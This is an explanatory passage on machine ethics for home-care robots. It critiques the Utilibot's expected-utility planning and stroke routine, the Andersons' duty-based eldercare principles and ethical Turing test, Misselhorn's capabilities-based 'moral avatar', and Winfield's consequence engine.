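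Cloos lists "consistent" probabilities as a benefit of this method. In statistics, that means the estimate approaches the right answer as the number of particles grows. But with 10,000 particles and the hourly risk above, an average of only 0.1 particles would switch to the stroke state each hour, and in about nine hours out of ten none would. If the user's stroke began in one of those hours, even a clear ECG reading would leave the estimate at zero, because there would be no stroke particle to give weight to. Engineers can add extra stroke particles and correct for them afterwards, but the basic method does not do this.

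### Mapping the dangers in the house

The Environment Network works in the same way, but its variables describe the home. It contains links such as P(Fall | WetFloor), the probability of a fall given a wet floor, and information about medicines, cleaning products, gases and sharp objects. The robot uses these to map where the dangerous products are and how likely an injury is in each place. Cloos would test it by bringing a new hazard into the house. The robot should recognise the object, link it to possible injuries and update the map.

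The right probabilities would be hard to find. Injury reports might show that one kitchen fall in ten happened on a wet floor, but the robot needs the chance that a person who walks on a wet floor will fall. Calculating that also requires knowing how often people cross wet floors safely, which hospitals do not record. A robot could count crossings in its own kitchen, but it would learn slowly because falls are rare.

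### Scoring the results

The Decision Network brings in actions from a list of tasks. Each action has preconditions and effects. To heat water for tea, for example, the robot needs water and a hot stove, and the effect is hot water. The network then compares actions by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes:

EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | a) U(s′)

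Here a is an action, s′ is a state that may follow it, and U(s′) is the value of that state. Cloos assigns −1000 to death and +1000 to optimal vital signs. Improvements count as positive and declines as negative.

Deciding when to mop is an example, here with invented numbers. A fall counts as −600 and a clean floor as +5. The chance of a fall is 0.02 if the robot mops now, while people are around, and 0.002 if it mops later. If it mops now, there is a 0.98 probability that the floor is clean and nobody falls, which is worth 5, and a 0.02 probability that the floor is clean but somebody falls, which is worth −595. The expected utility of mopping now is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × (−595) = −7.

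| Action | Chance of a fall on the wet floor | Score if a clean floor is worth 5 | Score if a clean floor is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop now | 0.02 | −7 | 3 |
| Mop later | 0.002 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| Do not mop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a clean floor is worth 5, the robot mops later, or leaves the floor dirty if it can't. If a clean floor is worth 15, the robot still mops later if it can, but otherwise it mops now. The switch comes at 12, which is the risk of a fall (0.02) times the harm assigned to it (600). The kitchen and the risk are the same in both cases, but the designer now treats one fall as being as bad as 40 clean floors are good, instead of 120.

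A robot that mopped once a week would cause about one fall a year at the higher risk and one in ten years at the lower. A family might well want to know which risk the designer had accepted. Vital signs can't be used to decide whether the risk is worth taking, because a clean floor doesn't affect measures such as blood pressure. Someone has to assign the clean floor a value on the scale by hand.

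Cloos believes that his scale avoids arbitrariness because the best values for vital signs are the same for all humans. This makes the end points of his scale reasonable, but it doesn't justify the values in between. In his example of body temperature, he assigns −1000 to 108°F (about 42°C), which he treats as fatal, and suggests −800 for a high fever of 104°F (40°C). Expected utility multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results, so a gamble with a 90% chance of death and a 10% chance of optimal vital signs is worth 0.9 × (−1000) + 0.1 × 1000 = −800. The robot would therefore rate a guaranteed fever of 104°F as no better than that gamble, which nobody with flu would accept.

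The −800 is only an illustration, and a designer could choose a number closer to zero. But temperature readings can't determine which number to choose. The designer would have to ask people what risks they would take to avoid a fever, and different people would give different answers.

There are too many combinations of symptoms for anyone to score each one, so Cloos groups outcomes by their attributes and treats the harms of a repeated stroke as cumulative. If the software simply added up the penalties, two conditions at −800 each would total −1600, which is worse than death at −1000. The designer would need a formula whose total levels off as it approaches −1000.

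### Planning several steps ahead

The Decision Network can choose between single actions, but many chores depend on a series of choices. The Wellnet Planner therefore treats the problem as a Markov decision process. This is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model T(s, a, s′), which gives the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s) for being in each state. Cloos takes the method from Russell and Norvig's textbook, where the central equation is:

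U(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) U(s′)

The long-term value U(s) of a state is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows if the robot always picks the best action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes results count for less the later they come. Solving the equation for every state yields a policy, a rule that gives the robot an action for each state.

Cloos solves it by policy iteration, which starts with any policy and keeps improving it. Suppose the floor is dirty and the kitchen is either busy or quiet. The results of mopping are worth −7 on average in a busy kitchen and 3.8 in a quiet one, as in the table. If the robot waits one period, the kitchen is then equally likely to be busy or quiet. The immediate reward in both states is 0, and γ is 0.9.

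The software starts with the policy of always mopping. The value of the busy state is then 0.9 × (−7) = −6.3, and that of the quiet state is 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42. The software then checks whether another action would do better in either state. Waiting in the busy kitchen is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × (−6.3) + 0.5 × 3.42), or about −1.3. This is higher than −6.3, so the software changes the policy to waiting when the kitchen is busy. Under the new policy, the value of the busy state rises to about 2.8, because the robot now waits for a quiet moment to mop. Another round of checks changes nothing, so the final policy is to wait while people are in the kitchen and mop when they have gone.

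The answer is sensible, but it depends on more than the danger. Suppose a clean floor is worth 15 and the household is so lively that a busy kitchen becomes quiet only one time in 50 when the robot waits. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, mopping at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and waiting is worth only about 1.9, so the robot mops among the family. If γ rises to 0.99, mopping at once is worth about 3 and waiting about 9.1, so the robot waits. Here γ determines how much risk the robot imposes on people in order to finish early, though an engineer might regard it as a technical setting.

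The rewards also settle conflicts between speed and safety. Cloos does not want a robot to take a cautious detour while somebody is having a stroke, so in an emergency he gives a high positive reward for reaching the telephone or the patient and a large negative reward for every other state. Suppose the penalty is 50 for each second spent elsewhere and 600 for knocking someone over. A short cut that saves one second but has a 5% chance of knocking someone over avoids a penalty of 50 and adds an expected penalty of 30, so the robot takes it. That may be right in a real emergency, but it would be reckless after a false alarm.

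Cloos uses the kitchen counter to explain the difference between R(s) and U(s). A robot that sprays cleaner on a bowl of fruit has not yet harmed anyone, but somebody may eat the fruit later. He gives the state in which the robot sprays food its own negative reward, and wants the robot to learn the link between that reward and the poisoning that may follow. The designer has to avoid counting the same poisoning twice, since U(s) already includes later harm.

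Another problem is that the User Network gives the planner probabilities, while an ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the robot knows which state it is in. For the first Utilibot, Cloos proposes a laboratory with enough sensors to make this assumption nearly true of the house, such as the PlaceLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but no laboratory can make the robot certain of the state of the user's brain. If the planner treats an alarm as the state "stroke", it will act as though the user is certainly having a stroke, although 1,049 out of 1,050 alarms are false.

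### What the robot would do about a stroke

Once the Utilibot recognises an emergency, it contacts the emergency services, gives the person a chewable aspirin, supplies oxygen through a mask, and sends the vital signs to the dispatcher or the hospital. Cloos calls these actions non-threatening and applies all four to a stroke. Current first-aid guidance for stroke supports calling the emergency services but not routinely giving aspirin or oxygen.

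Aspirin reduces clotting, which can help when a clot has blocked an artery. But some strokes come from a burst blood vessel, and aspirin can make the bleeding worse. The two kinds of stroke can look the same, so doctors use a brain scan to tell them apart. Resuscitation Council UK recommends 300 mg of aspirin for chest pain that seems to come from the heart, but does not include aspirin in its advice on stroke. The American Heart Association (2024), in guidelines written with the American Red Cross, lists 162–325 mg for chest pain among its main messages, but its main message on stroke is about recognizing one. Cloos's dose for a stroke, 160–325 mg, is almost the same as the American dose for chest pain. He took it from a 1997 manual on cardiac life support and may have carried over advice meant for heart attacks.

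According to Cloos, a stroke can also make part of the ECG look like that of a heart attack. A robot that relied heavily on the ECG might then give aspirin for a heart attack to someone with bleeding in the brain.

The Decision Network could in principle handle this better than a fixed list of four actions. Suppose that 85% of strokes come from clots, and that giving aspirin has a utility of +20 in those cases and −200 when the cause is bleeding. The expected utility of giving it is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 200 = −13, so the robot should not give it. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the kind of check that Cloos's emergency routine skips. The routine seems hard coded, although Cloos criticised Care-O-bot's designers for hard coding safety.

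Resuscitation Council UK advises giving oxygen after a stroke only if the first-aider is trained to do so and the person shows signs of low oxygen, such as a blue tinge to the lips. The American Heart Association warns that extra oxygen can harm people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, and says that first-aiders should not raise their oxygen saturation above 92%. The Utilibot's monitor measures oxygen saturation, so the robot could follow this limit, although the association notes that these sensors have many limitations. The robot would also be carrying an oxygen tank while it made tea on a gas stove. Because oxygen makes fires burn much more intensely, the Environment Network ought to include the robot itself as a hazard.

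Calling for help is the best part of the routine, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the emergency is. Suppose that a needless call has a utility of −1 and a prompt call during a real stroke has a utility of 300. Calling then has an expected utility of about −0.7 after the monitor's alarm alone, rising to about 11 if the user also fails the face, arm and speech check. With these numbers, the robot should check first and call at once if the user fails. A robot that skipped the check would call an ambulance needlessly 88 times a year and, if it followed the rest of the routine, would offer a healthy person an aspirin each time.

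The person may also refuse treatment. The American Heart Association tells first-aiders to obtain consent and to respect an alert person's right to decline care. A scale of vital signs does not measure refusal, so a robot that followed the scale alone would not treat the user pushing the mask away as a reason to stop.

None of the association's 179 first-aid recommendations rests on its highest grade of evidence, and 78 rest on expert opinion. They are good enough to guide a person with some common sense, but they don't give the robot exact probabilities to calculate with. The guidance also changes, so somebody would have to revise the robot's emergency routine, just as Cloos planned online updates for its information on medicines.

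### Objections and the reply from criteria

Critics had attacked the idea of a utilitarian machine before the Utilibot. One objection, which Cloos cites from the 2004 paper by the Andersons and Armen, is that act utilitarianism requires the action that will in fact turn out best, and only an omniscient being could know which one that is. Another, from a 2000 paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser, is that no computer could finish the calculation in time, because it would have to cover every consequence of every action, for everybody affected and for all time.

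Cloos replies that both objections are based on confusing a criterion for right action with a procedure for making decisions. Utilitarianism is the criterion, and it does not require anyone to decide by working out the whole sum. A robot can decide by a different method, and Cloos chooses expected utility. Suppose the Utilibot waits until the kitchen is quiet and mops when the chance of a fall is 1 in 500, but the user's father comes down unexpectedly and breaks his hip. Mopping was the wrong action by the utilitarian criterion, since leaving the floor dirty would have been better, but it may still have been the best decision available.

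This is a good answer to the objection from omniscience. People also have to act on probabilities, and it would be odd to demand more of a household robot. It answers the objection from intractability only in part, because the substitute is itself hard to compute. A model with 30 yes-or-no facts about the user and the house has 2³⁰ possible states, more than a billion, and a policy has to cover all of them. Cloos recognises that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially. Grouping outcomes by attributes makes them easier to score, but it does not reduce the number of states the planner must find an action for.

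Kuipers, in *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, agrees that no individual agent can calculate the effects of its actions on the long-term welfare of society. He regards expected utility as a heuristic because it is practical to calculate only in models far simpler than the real world. He wants robots to use two other heuristics as well. Rules can quickly exclude an action, and stored cases can show what a good agent did in a similar situation. In one of his examples, a surgeon could save five people by sacrificing a patient. Counting lives favours the sacrifice, but a good surgeon would not betray the patient's trust.

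Under his proposal, a rule against mopping while somebody is likely to cross the kitchen floor would exclude that option before the robot added up any scores. A designer could then raise the value of a clean floor to 15 without putting anyone at risk. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as "likely", but a family can understand and argue about a limit of, say, one crossing in a hundred moppings more easily than a value of 15 on a scale with death at one end.

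Cloos's reply also assumes that the procedure aims at what the criterion requires. The first Utilibot's procedure does not, because it counts only the user's well-being, and utilitarianism counts everyone's. A visitor who slips on the wet floor wears no monitor and has no profile, so the robot may leave the fall out of its score. It may also leave out the harm to the stranger who waits longer for an ambulance because the robot has called one needlessly. Cloos presents the limit to one user as a prudent way to begin, which is reasonable in a laboratory, but in a home with guests the robot would need at least a rule that protected everyone else.

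Monitoring vital signs also only partly addresses Brooks's complaint that robots cannot recognise harm, because the pulse changes only after the person has fallen. The user may also take the monitor off to shower, when a fall is likely. And vital signs can change for good reasons. Climbing the stairs raises the pulse, so a robot that compared every reading with a resting optimum might advise its user to avoid all physical activity.

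### Later Utilibots and a robot that serves food

Cloos planned to deal with some of these limits in later versions. Utilibot 2.0 would measure well-being partly by pleasure and pain, following the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Users would also fill in a questionnaire about how healthy they felt. The robot would suggest exercise, read electronic books aloud and listen while users talked about their thoughts and feelings. It would also watch for more emergencies, including choking and drowning.

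Utilibot 2.0 would also plan differently, using a partially observable Markov decision process. In this process, the robot bases its choices on a belief state, which gives a probability for each state it might be in. After an alarm, the robot would plan for a 0.1% chance of a stroke and a 99.9% chance of none. Asking a question could then be the best action because the answer would change those probabilities. The planner could therefore use the networks' probabilities, but it would need much more computation. There are infinitely many possible belief states, and exact solutions can be computed only for small problems.

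Measuring pleasure is also difficult. Exercise may hurt today and help next year, and a cigarette does the reverse. The robot needs a rule for weighing comfort now against health later, and the questionnaire alone does not provide one.

Utilibot 3.0 would aim at something close to happiness. Since much of a person's happiness depends on others, Cloos adds a second person to the robot's calculations and proposes using game theory, the study of decisions by several agents who affect one another. He does not say how the robot should weigh one person's happiness against the other's, and game theory alone does not provide a way to do so. A robot that modelled a couple this way might predict their quarrels well but still have no basis for deciding whose interests to favour. Kuipers also points out that when each participant maximises a self-centred utility, all of them can end up worse off than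 if they had cooperated.

Van Dang, Tran and colleagues (2017) described working software for a utilitarian home robot in *Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory*. The robot runs on Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a general framework for software that imitates aspects of human thinking. As Tolmeijer and colleagues explain, the robot receives information about the members of a family. When one of them makes a request, it gives each possible response a utility under each of Asimov's three laws and chooses the response with the highest total. It can obey, disobey, or partially obey by offering an alternative.

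The requests were for food. Suppose a grandmother with diabetes asks for cake. The scores are again invented. Serving it gets −8 under the law against harm and +5 under the law of obedience, a total of −3. Refusing gets 0 and −5, a total of −5. Offering berries instead gets +1 and +2, a total of +3, so the robot offers them. The law of self-preservation plays no part here.

Adding the scores together lets obedience outweigh harm to a human being, which never happens under the laws in Asimov's stories. If the kitchen has no berries, the robot in this example serves the cake, because −3 is better than −5. A designer could prevent this by making the penalties for harm so large that no order could outweigh them. But the robot would then refuse to serve a biscuit over the slightest risk, and the diabetic grandmother might reasonably object to that too.

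The evidence that the robot works is thin. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviews nine systems, reports that this one ran only as a computer simulation with simulated family members. Its developers counted a run as successful if the software ranked the available actions and selected the one with the highest utility. That tests only whether the program can find the largest number in a list, not whether the numbers are right or whether a person with diabetes would be better off. Hajdas found no shared benchmark among the nine systems. The developers of the Soar robot proposed adding moral rules to its utilitarian reasoning.

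The follow-up *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot* (Van Dang, Jun and colleagues, 2018) adds emergency response and focuses on elderly and ill people. The robot uses priority values that reflect a family's circumstances or the urgency of an emergency, and follows a set order when selecting a food or recommending another. The researchers conclude from their experiments that its decisions are ethically valid and comply with both the original and the modified laws. But they wrote the modifications, so compliance with the modified laws is weak evidence that the robot chooses well for the people it feeds.

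## Weighing duties learned from judged cases

The Soar robot adds all its scores together, while the Andersons, whose principle about accountable machines Cloos borrowed, keep harm, autonomy and other considerations separate. They did not do this in their early program Jeremy, which they wrote with Chris Armen and named after Bentham. According to Misselhorn's *Machine Ethics in Care*, Jeremy calculates expected utility from the user's own estimates of each person's pleasure or suffering, on a scale from −2 to 2. Doubts about fairness then led the Andersons to the philosopher W. D. Ross.

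Ross held that people have several "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, each of which is binding unless another duty outweighs it. He left the weighing to intuition, but a robot needs a procedure. The Andersons try to learn one from cases in which ethicists agree on the right action. They think a machine should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

### How the eldercare robot chooses an action

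*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) applies the method to a robot that looks after an elderly person and describes a simulated version and a real one. An earlier prototype ran on Nao, a humanoid 58 centimetres tall that can talk, recognise faces and grasp objects.

The robot has six possible actions. It can charge its battery, fetch a medicine and remind the patient to take it, or engage a patient who has not moved for some time. It can also warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to a position to wait for a task.

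*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how a care robot chooses its actions. The robot first uses sensor data and information from the carers to form ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, converts these into a table with a row for each action and a column for each of seven duties. The duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm to the patient, do the patient good, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. Each cell holds 1 or 2 if the action satisfies the duty, −1 or −2 if it violates the duty, and 0 if it does neither.

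A learned principle then compares the rows two at a time. The robot uses it to sort the actions and carries out the first.

The values change as the day goes on. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine a robot called ETHEL in an assisted-living home. A resident who is busy talking puts off a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and ETHEL accepts this because little is at stake. By the second reminder, according to his doctor, he will soon be in a lot of pain without it. When he ignores ETHEL again, it tells a nurse. ETHEL applies the same principle both times, but waiting would do more harm the second time. In EthEl, the reminder system the Andersons actually programmed, a doctor or nurse enters the greatest harm that could follow from a missed dose and when to expect it.

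### Learning a principle from cases

A case consists of two possible actions and a verdict on which is better. Misselhorn gives an example in which a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, at the risk of fairly minor complications. Accepting the refusal scores 2 for autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for doing good. Trying again to persuade the patient scores −1, 1 and 1. Simple addition would favour persuasion by 1 to 0, but ethicists decide the verdict.

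This type of dilemma has 18 possible combinations of scores. The Andersons' software derived a principle from the verdicts on four of them, and that principle gave the right answer for the other 14. It says that a carer should challenge a patient's refusal if doing so violates the patient's autonomy only slightly and the patient would otherwise suffer some harm or lose a great benefit. The result is less impressive because somebody had already reduced the dilemma to three duties and a few degrees of each.

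The learning method is inductive logic programming, which looks for a logical rule that accepts every positive example and rejects every negative one. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), EthEl and the medical advice program MedEthEx both use it to learn when one action "supersedes" another. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a general version that also builds up the list of duties in a dialogue with an ethicist, and demonstrates it on a car that can take control from its driver. The car's duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy.

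In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist says that the car should not take control. Subtracting the scores for taking control from those for leaving the driver alone gives (0, 0, 2), where the third number is for autonomy. The software also creates the reverse case, (0, 0, −2), which the rule must reject. The software starts with the most permissive rule, a lower bound of −2 for every duty, and raises the bounds until the rule rejects the reverse case. Raising the bound for autonomy to −1 is enough.

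In the second case, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take control. The difference is (0, 2, −2). The existing rule wrongly rejects this case, because −2 is below the bound for autonomy, and wrongly accepts its reverse, (0, −2, 2). The software therefore raises the bound for lane keeping to −1, which excludes the reverse case, and adds an alternative rule that accepts any action that scores at least 1 higher on lane keeping than the alternative. An action is now preferable if it satisfies either rule.

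If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to find a difference between them and represent it with a new duty or a finer scale for an old one. The scales for collisions and harm were widened from ±1 to ±2 to handle a later case, in which the driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind.

Anderson and Anderson prefer such rules to a weighted sum like Gips's. They say they have proved that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact, and an engineer can trace each rule to the cases that produced it. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the result geometrically. Each duty is a dimension, and the inequalities cut the space of possible differences into regions.

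For medicine reminders, GenEth learned when to notify an overseer that a patient has not taken a dose. In the principle, Δ stands for the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying. The robot should notify if at least one of these lines is true:

- Δ(minimise harm) ≥ 1
- Δ(maximise benefit) ≥ 3
- Δ(minimise harm) ≥ −1 and Δ(maximise benefit) ≥ −3 and Δ(respect autonomy) ≥ −1

The robot should notify if doing so better protects the patient from harm, secures a much larger benefit, or is not much worse in any respect.

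In Anderson and Anderson's example, notifying scores 1 for minimising harm and −1 for autonomy, and keeping quiet scores −1 and 1. The difference for harm is 2, so the robot notifies under the first line. Suppose instead that missing the dose does no harm and that notifying scores 1 for benefit against −1 for keeping quiet. The difference of 2 is too small for the second line, and the third fails because notifying is 2 worse for autonomy, so the robot respects the refusal. If the difference in benefit were 4, it would notify. At exactly 3, each action satisfies the principle when compared with the other, so they tie and the robot may do either.

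Ties can also hide serious gaps. The car's final principle, learned from six cases, has five alternative rules. Consider two actions that are equal except that one causes a collision and the other prevents it. The safer action satisfies the rule about collisions, but the other satisfies a rule that sets limits for lane keeping, autonomy, speed and harm to people but not for collisions. The two therefore tie, even though one is clearly better. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle learned from so few cases does not cover everything, and they expect further cases to refine it, but somebody would have to think of those cases before a robot met them in a home.

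### A patient refuses medicine

The eldercare robot's own principle has ten rules, and each rule sets a lower bound for every one of the seven duties. Liao and colleagues apply it to the case of a patient who has refused a medicine after one reminder. The robot has a full battery and has not yet given a warning. The table leaves out the duties concerning non-interaction and immobility because every action scores 0 for both.

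| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Warning the patient is 2 better than waiting at minimising harm, 2 worse at doing good and 1 worse for autonomy. Under the seventh rule, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 better at minimising harm, no more than 2 worse at doing good, no more than 1 worse at honouring commitments and no worse at preventing immobility. Warning meets all these conditions, and waiting is not preferable to warning under any of the ten rules. Notifying protects the patient equally well but intrudes more, so it comes second. The full order is warn, notify, wait, charge, engage,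 remind.

Changing a single number in the table can change what the robot does:

| Change to one "minimise harm" value | First action |
|---|---|
| None | Warn |
| Warning falls from 1 to 0 | Notify |
| Waiting rises from −1 to 1 | Wait |
| Reminding again rises from −1 to 2 | Remind again |

The first change would make sense if the patient had already ignored a warning, since another would do little to prevent harm. The second might be right if the doctor had said the dose could safely wait.

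The original order ranks a second reminder last, which many carers would find odd. The first reminder has much better values. In a table from Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, reminding the patient honours a commitment and every other action breaks one, so the robot reminds the patient. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a related dilemma, in which a resident acknowledges the reminder but the robot detects that they have not taken the medicine. One of the robot's options is a follow-up reminder that suggests taking the medicine but leaves the resident free to choose. The robot's choice therefore depends heavily on the values in the table, which the Andersons' principle cannot correct. Those values come from a decision tree based on examples that the project's ethicist provided.

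The robot's perceptions can also be wrong, and many of its warnings may be false, as with the Utilibot's stroke alarms. If a patient misses 20 of 400 doses, and the robot notices all of these but also overlooks one in 20 of the doses he took, about half of its warnings will be false. Liao and colleagues add a way to resolve contradictory perceptions, such as a battery that appears both low and fully charged, but a mistaken perception that the patient refused a dose may not contradict any other perception. Anderson and Anderson leave probability to other parts of the system, but a yes-or-no perception doesn't record how probable it is.

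### The ethical Turing test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's. The Andersons' ethical Turing test instead compares a machine's choices in moral dilemmas with those of ethicists. To test GenEth, they gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medicine reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

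One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The other four ranged from 75% to 89%. About 60% of the questions were cases the software had trained on, and the learning method guarantees that a principle fits its training cases. Only about 11 dilemmas were new. A majority agreed with the system in all of them, but by the 3/n rule, a majority could still reject its answer in up to about one new dilemma in four. The Andersons also chose the dilemmas themselves, so they may not be typical of what a robot would encounter.

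The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment. The Andersons reply that nobody is likely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine. But a home robot makes a small version of the same decision when it keeps reminding someone to take medicine.

They also expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethically relevant features would raise agreement. It probably would, but it would also make the test easier than a real home, where nobody points out those features to the robot. The test measures whether ethicists accept the principle's verdicts on described situations. It doesn't show that a robot can recognise those situations or that patients like how it treats them.

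### The criticism from the capabilities approach

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn calls the Andersons' system the most detailed and promising attempt of its kind, but rejects it for home care. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) doubts that anyone is an expert in ethics the way a cardiologist is an expert in hearts. Reasonable people weigh the same considerations differently, and in a liberal democracy each person may choose how to live, so it would be paternalistic to let ethicists decide how much an old woman's privacy should count in her own bedroom. The Andersons have since looked for ways to include public opinion, but Misselhorn replies that this only adds the majority's view to the experts'.

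She also finds the duties too coarse. The duty to do good to a patient covers both physical health and mental well-being, which can conflict, and the list has no separate duties for dignity, privacy or play. Finally, she objects that the robot applies its principle rigidly, regardless of what the particular patient values.

The Andersons can partly answer the charge of rigidity, because a fixed principle can take different inputs for different patients. In their discussion of the man who asks for a fourth glass of wine, reported by Poulsen and colleagues, the doctor may have told the robot to contact her if he starts to drink heavily, because this could be a sign of depression or because alcohol would interfere with his medication. The robot would then refuse and contact her, while another patient's robot might pour the wine. But the doctor supplies this information, and Misselhorn wants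 the patient's own values to count.

Misselhorn is right that a patient's own values can count for little at present, as the case of the refused medicine shows. The rule that prefers warning to waiting sets its bound for autonomy at −4, the lowest difference possible. Even if waiting scored 2 for autonomy and warning scored −2, the robot would still not wait. A patient who cared about her independence more than anything else therefore could not change the outcome, even if the robot scored it as highly as the scale allows.

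Misselhorn's alternative starts from the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen. Capabilities are what people need to be able to do and to be to flourish, such as having bodily health, using their minds and forming their own idea of a good life. Misselhorn proposes giving the robot a framework of such values in advance and letting it learn how its user weighs them. People may weigh these values differently, and their priorities may shift with age in ways younger designers cannot easily anticipate.

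She lays out the work in four steps. Researchers first interview people who need care about which values matter to them. They then write everyday scenarios in which those values conflict. For example, the robot must decide how soon to intervene if its user is not moving, or whether to constantly send medical data to a hospital. Programmers next turn the scenarios into algorithms. Finally, each user answers questions about the scenarios, and the robot builds a profile from the answers. A user who values independence and worries little about health gets fewer interruptions. The robot keeps adjusting the profile, accepts corrections at any time, and switches itself off if a fault makes it unsafe.

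As of 2019, nobody had built Misselhorn's proposed system. The questioning alone could tire the user, since asking once about each pair among seven values takes 21 questions. The answers would still leave open how much of one value the user would give up for another.

Some answers may also be poor guides because they reflect what Misselhorn discusses as adaptive preferences, which are wishes distorted by hardship or oppression. An old man who feels useless, for example, may say that he does not deserve help. Misselhorn would address this through group discussions with ethicists and through the list of capabilities to which everyone is entitled. But the discussions take place before the robot reaches the man's home, where he may still train it to leave him on the floor after a fall. To prevent this, the designers would have to set a minimum weight for health that no user could lower. This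 minimum would be a principle fixed in advance, though a much more limited one than the Andersons'.

### A robot as its user's moral stand-in

Misselhorn calls the ideal result a "moral avatar", a robot that represents or extends its user's moral character. She intends it for people who are physically frail but mentally able to run their own lives, and who want to stay at home. It might protect their autonomy better than a human carer would. A daughter, for example, may insist on the medicine because she is frightened or thinks her father's reasons for refusing it are foolish, but a robot that had learned his values would have no views of its own to impose on him.

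A follower of Kant might object that people give up part of their dignity when they hand moral decisions to a machine. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only when users cannot decide for themselves, that training it exercises their moral judgement, and that they can always overrule it. The last reply is the weakest, because a man who has fainted cannot overrule anything, and that is when the profile matters most. He may also have answered the questions in good health and since changed his mind without telling the robot.

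One could instead give the user a robot that he steers by remote control, which would leave every decision with him. Misselhorn points out that such a robot could not remind him to take medicine he was about to forget. A remote operator employed by a company could remind him, but might bring in outside values, as a relative might.

Another objection is that autonomy is the wrong ideal for care, because every care relationship involves dependence and vulnerability. On this view, people who cling to their independence misunderstand what matters. Misselhorn finds this patronising, and it seems odd to tell someone that her wish to wash without help is a mistake. But Misselhorn accepts that a robot must not become an excuse for leaving old people alone, since carers are often their only regular company.

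An avatar that accurately reproduces its user's values would also reproduce his faults. If a man cares little about his neighbours' sleep, his avatar would play his radio at midnight. Misselhorn therefore limits the avatar to decisions that mainly affect the user, and she rules out this design for self-driving cars because they endanger other people. Many decisions in a home affect others too. If the man's wife shares the bedroom, constant monitoring that reassures him may invade her privacy, and the robot cannot decide from his profile alone whether to keep watching.

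## Checking a planned action before carrying it out

The Utilibot and the Andersons' eldercare robot are meant to find the right action. An engineer can instead leave the planning to other software and put a check between the planner and the motors. The check receives a planned action and the latest sensor data, then passes the action on, blocks it or replaces it. The planner can then change, for example after a week of learning, while the check stays the same. Engineers can also test the check without testing everything else the robot does.

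Researchers have tried simulating a robot's planned action, running it through a fixed tree of questions, and asking a language model whether it breaks a written rule.

### Simulating the action first

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a check called a consequence engine, built by Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The engine uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to simulate every action open to the robot, and scores each result for the robot and for any human nearby. The score is 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine lets the robot choose as usual among the safe actions. Otherwise, it allows only the actions that are least bad for the human.

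Suppose a person is walking towards a hole. If the robot continues on its way, the person falls in, and the engine gives this outcome a harm score of 10. If the robot steps into the person's path, they collide, and the score is 4. The engine therefore chooses the collision, which the robot would normally avoid. Unlike an expected-utility calculation, this one contains no probabilities, so a fall that would happen one time in 500 either happens in the simulation or does not.

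The team tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small, simple robots. One had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while other e-pucks played humans heading for the hole. These "humans" turned away from obstacles, so the robot could save them by getting in their way. With one human, it succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues don't report the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how precise these percentages are.

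The robot never failed when there was only one human to save, so it is odd that it so often saved nobody when there were two. Dennis and colleagues mention noise, which human moved first, and whether the robot had time to reach both as possible causes. Another likely cause is that a robot that recalculates its best action at every step can turn back and forth between two people and reach neither in time.

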